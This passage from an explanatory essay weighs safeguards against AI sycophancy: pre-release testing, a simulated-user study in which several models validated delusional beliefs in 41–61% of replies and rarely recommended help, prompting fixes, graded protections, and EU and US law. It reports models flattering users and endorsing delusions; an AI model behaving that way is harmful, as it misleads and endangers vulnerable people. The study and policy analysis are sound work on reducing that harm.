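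Tests before release are another universal safeguard, because they can stop an unusually sycophantic model from reaching anyone. Detecting rare failures requires a large test: to be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in 2,000, a company would need about 6,000 test conversations with no failures. Many would have to be long, since short ones would miss problems that build up. Georgetown Law also suggests asking companies whether they will publish such tests before each release, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth.

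Many users prefer validation, and those who feel rebuffed by a less agreeable model may switch to a more flattering competitor or stop asking for advice that was helping them. Rose's account of public health explains why companies have little reason to accept these drawbacks. Each user gains only a small reduction in risk but notices the colder tone.

Small harms also add up across a large population. In the first example, the universal safeguard prevented harm to 496 people per million. If it also drove 0.1% of users away from support they needed, and that harmed them just as seriously, it would harm 1,000 people per million, more than it helped. Rose therefore held that removing an unnatural exposure, such as tobacco smoke, is probably safe, but that adding a new protective treatment requires good evidence of safety. Training out flattery resembles removing an exposure, while adding warnings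 and challenges to every conversation resembles adding a treatment.

Some safeguards can apply to all users without making replies noticeably worse. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

### Tests with simulated delusional users

*Lost in Delusion* provides the most detailed test of how models respond to false beliefs in longer conversations. The researchers created 30 fictional users based on features of 40 published cases. Some believed that a chatbot was conscious, some depended on it emotionally and some had a spiritual mission. A language model played each user through 16 exchanges, in which the user grew more distressed and, in the last four, talked about self-harm or harming others. In matched conversations, the same users were equally distressed but had no delusion.

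The study tested six models in 4,200 conversations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no company able to monitor its users, and the model's own training may be their only safeguard.

The weaker models detected the distress but didn't act on it. When asked to judge how distressed a user was, they rated the distress as at least moderate in 88% or more of the late exchanges, with or without a delusion. Yet OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, recommended help at least once during those exchanges in 66% of conversations without a delusion and only 22% of those with one. A detector that measures distress alone would therefore not fix the problem.

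Accepting the user's premises reduced recommendations to seek help only when the premises were delusional. Comforting the user reduced them about equally in both kinds of conversation, so emotional warmth did not explain the difference. Psychiatrists treating psychosis aim to acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing that its cause is real. GPT-5.5 came close to doing this. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe but more dismissive of users' feelings, averaging 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Some loss of warmth may therefore be avoidable.

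The researchers also tried to improve the four weaker models with extra instructions. A fixed safety instruction in every conversation led them to recommend help more often but did not significantly reduce their agreement with delusions. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before answering reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations but not in delusional ones. Agreement with delusions fell significantly only when the model first judged whether the user was delusional and then wrote itself advice on how to respond.

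That method is a targeted safeguard that depends on a poor detector. Llama-3.1-8B misclassified 62% of messages from non-delusional users as delusional, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional ones. The two best models didn't need this step, which favours building good responses into the model over adding a detector afterwards.

These tests measure what models write, not what happens to people. The fictional users had no persecutory delusions, and 16 exchanges are few compared with the thousands in some real cases. In a test by Common Sense Media (2026), human testers posed as teenagers in crisis. Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when the testers pushed back or changed the subject.

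### A universal floor with more protection above it

Companies can combine the two safeguards. In the earlier examples, suppose the universal safeguard first lowers everyone's risk by 20%, and the targeted one then halves the remaining risk for 90% of the high-risk group. Together they prevent harm to 676 people per million if everyone else's risk is 0.2%, and to 300 if it is 0.01%. In both cases, this is more than either safeguard prevents alone, so a company that doesn't know how risk is distributed would prevent more harm by combining them than by choosing one.

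Under the minimum standards for every user, the model would not invent facts, endorse delusions or praise dangerous plans. Protection could then increase in steps as the evidence of danger grows. After a few strange messages, the model might question a belief more actively. After several hours of escalating conversation, it might suggest a break, stop carrying the topic over from earlier chats and recommend talking to someone. Only strong evidence of immediate danger would bring in a human reviewer or a relative.

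This ordering follows from the rate of false flags. With about 11 false flags for each correct one, a response is worthwhile only if it helps each person in danger at least 11 times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. Mild, reversible responses can meet that test with an imperfect detector, but intrusive ones need a far more accurate one. Graded steps are also useful whether or not vulnerable users form a distinct group, or taxon. If risk is continuous, graded steps avoid leaving someone just below a cut-off with nothing. If there is a taxon, its members should reach the higher steps more often, provided that the signals can identify them.

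Some researchers want to adjust sycophancy to each user. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests that a new employee who lacks confidence may benefit from more encouragement, while an experienced manager may trust a blunter tool more. Its experiment has not yet produced results on who benefits. In the meantime, a company could let users choose the tone while keeping the facts the same for everyone.

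Letting users set the overall amount of sycophancy would be riskier. People who like flattery would choose more of it, and nobody knows whether they are also the people it harms most. If the company chose each user's setting instead, it would need a profile of their insecurities, which it could also use to keep them talking. The company would also have a financial reason to treat whatever brings users back as good for them.

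### How the law draws the line

European law protects both listed groups and people in general. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company can breach it even if it did not intend the system's effects. Someone with a long-term psychotic disorder would probably count as disabled. Someone who is lonely, craves approval or is highly prone to psychosis but undiagnosed might not fit any of these categories.

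Another ban in the same Act protects everyone, but it covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It probably does not extend to flattery, because a model can learn from users' approval to flatter them without anyone designing it to manipulate them.

EU consumer law usually judges a commercial practice by its likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. If the practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, a court considers the average member of that group instead. Credulity is closer to susceptibility to sycophantic AI than any vulnerability the AI Act lists. But credulity is a matter of degree, so credulous consumers may not form a "clearly identifiable" group.

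American states have mostly based their rules for companion chatbots on what users say and how old they are. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind every user at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California has required a crisis procedure for all users since January 2026, but it requires three-hourly reminders to take a break only for users the operator knows are minors. An operator with weak age detection may therefore have fewer duties. Neither law limits sycophancy. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court also ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some involving AI chatbots.

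In a 2021 study for the European consumer organisation BEUC, the legal scholar Natali Helberger and colleagues rejected the idea of a separate vulnerable group. They argued that everyone is vulnerable online because companies can observe people continuously, learn what influences each of them and adapt accordingly. On this view, vulnerability depends on the situation as much as on the person. This view fits the cases in which people with no known history of mental illness became delusional after sleepless nights with a chatbot, and it supports a duty to limit sycophancy for all users. But people differ greatly in how much danger they are in at any moment, so regulators would also need rules for acute cases, like the crisis procedures in New York and California.
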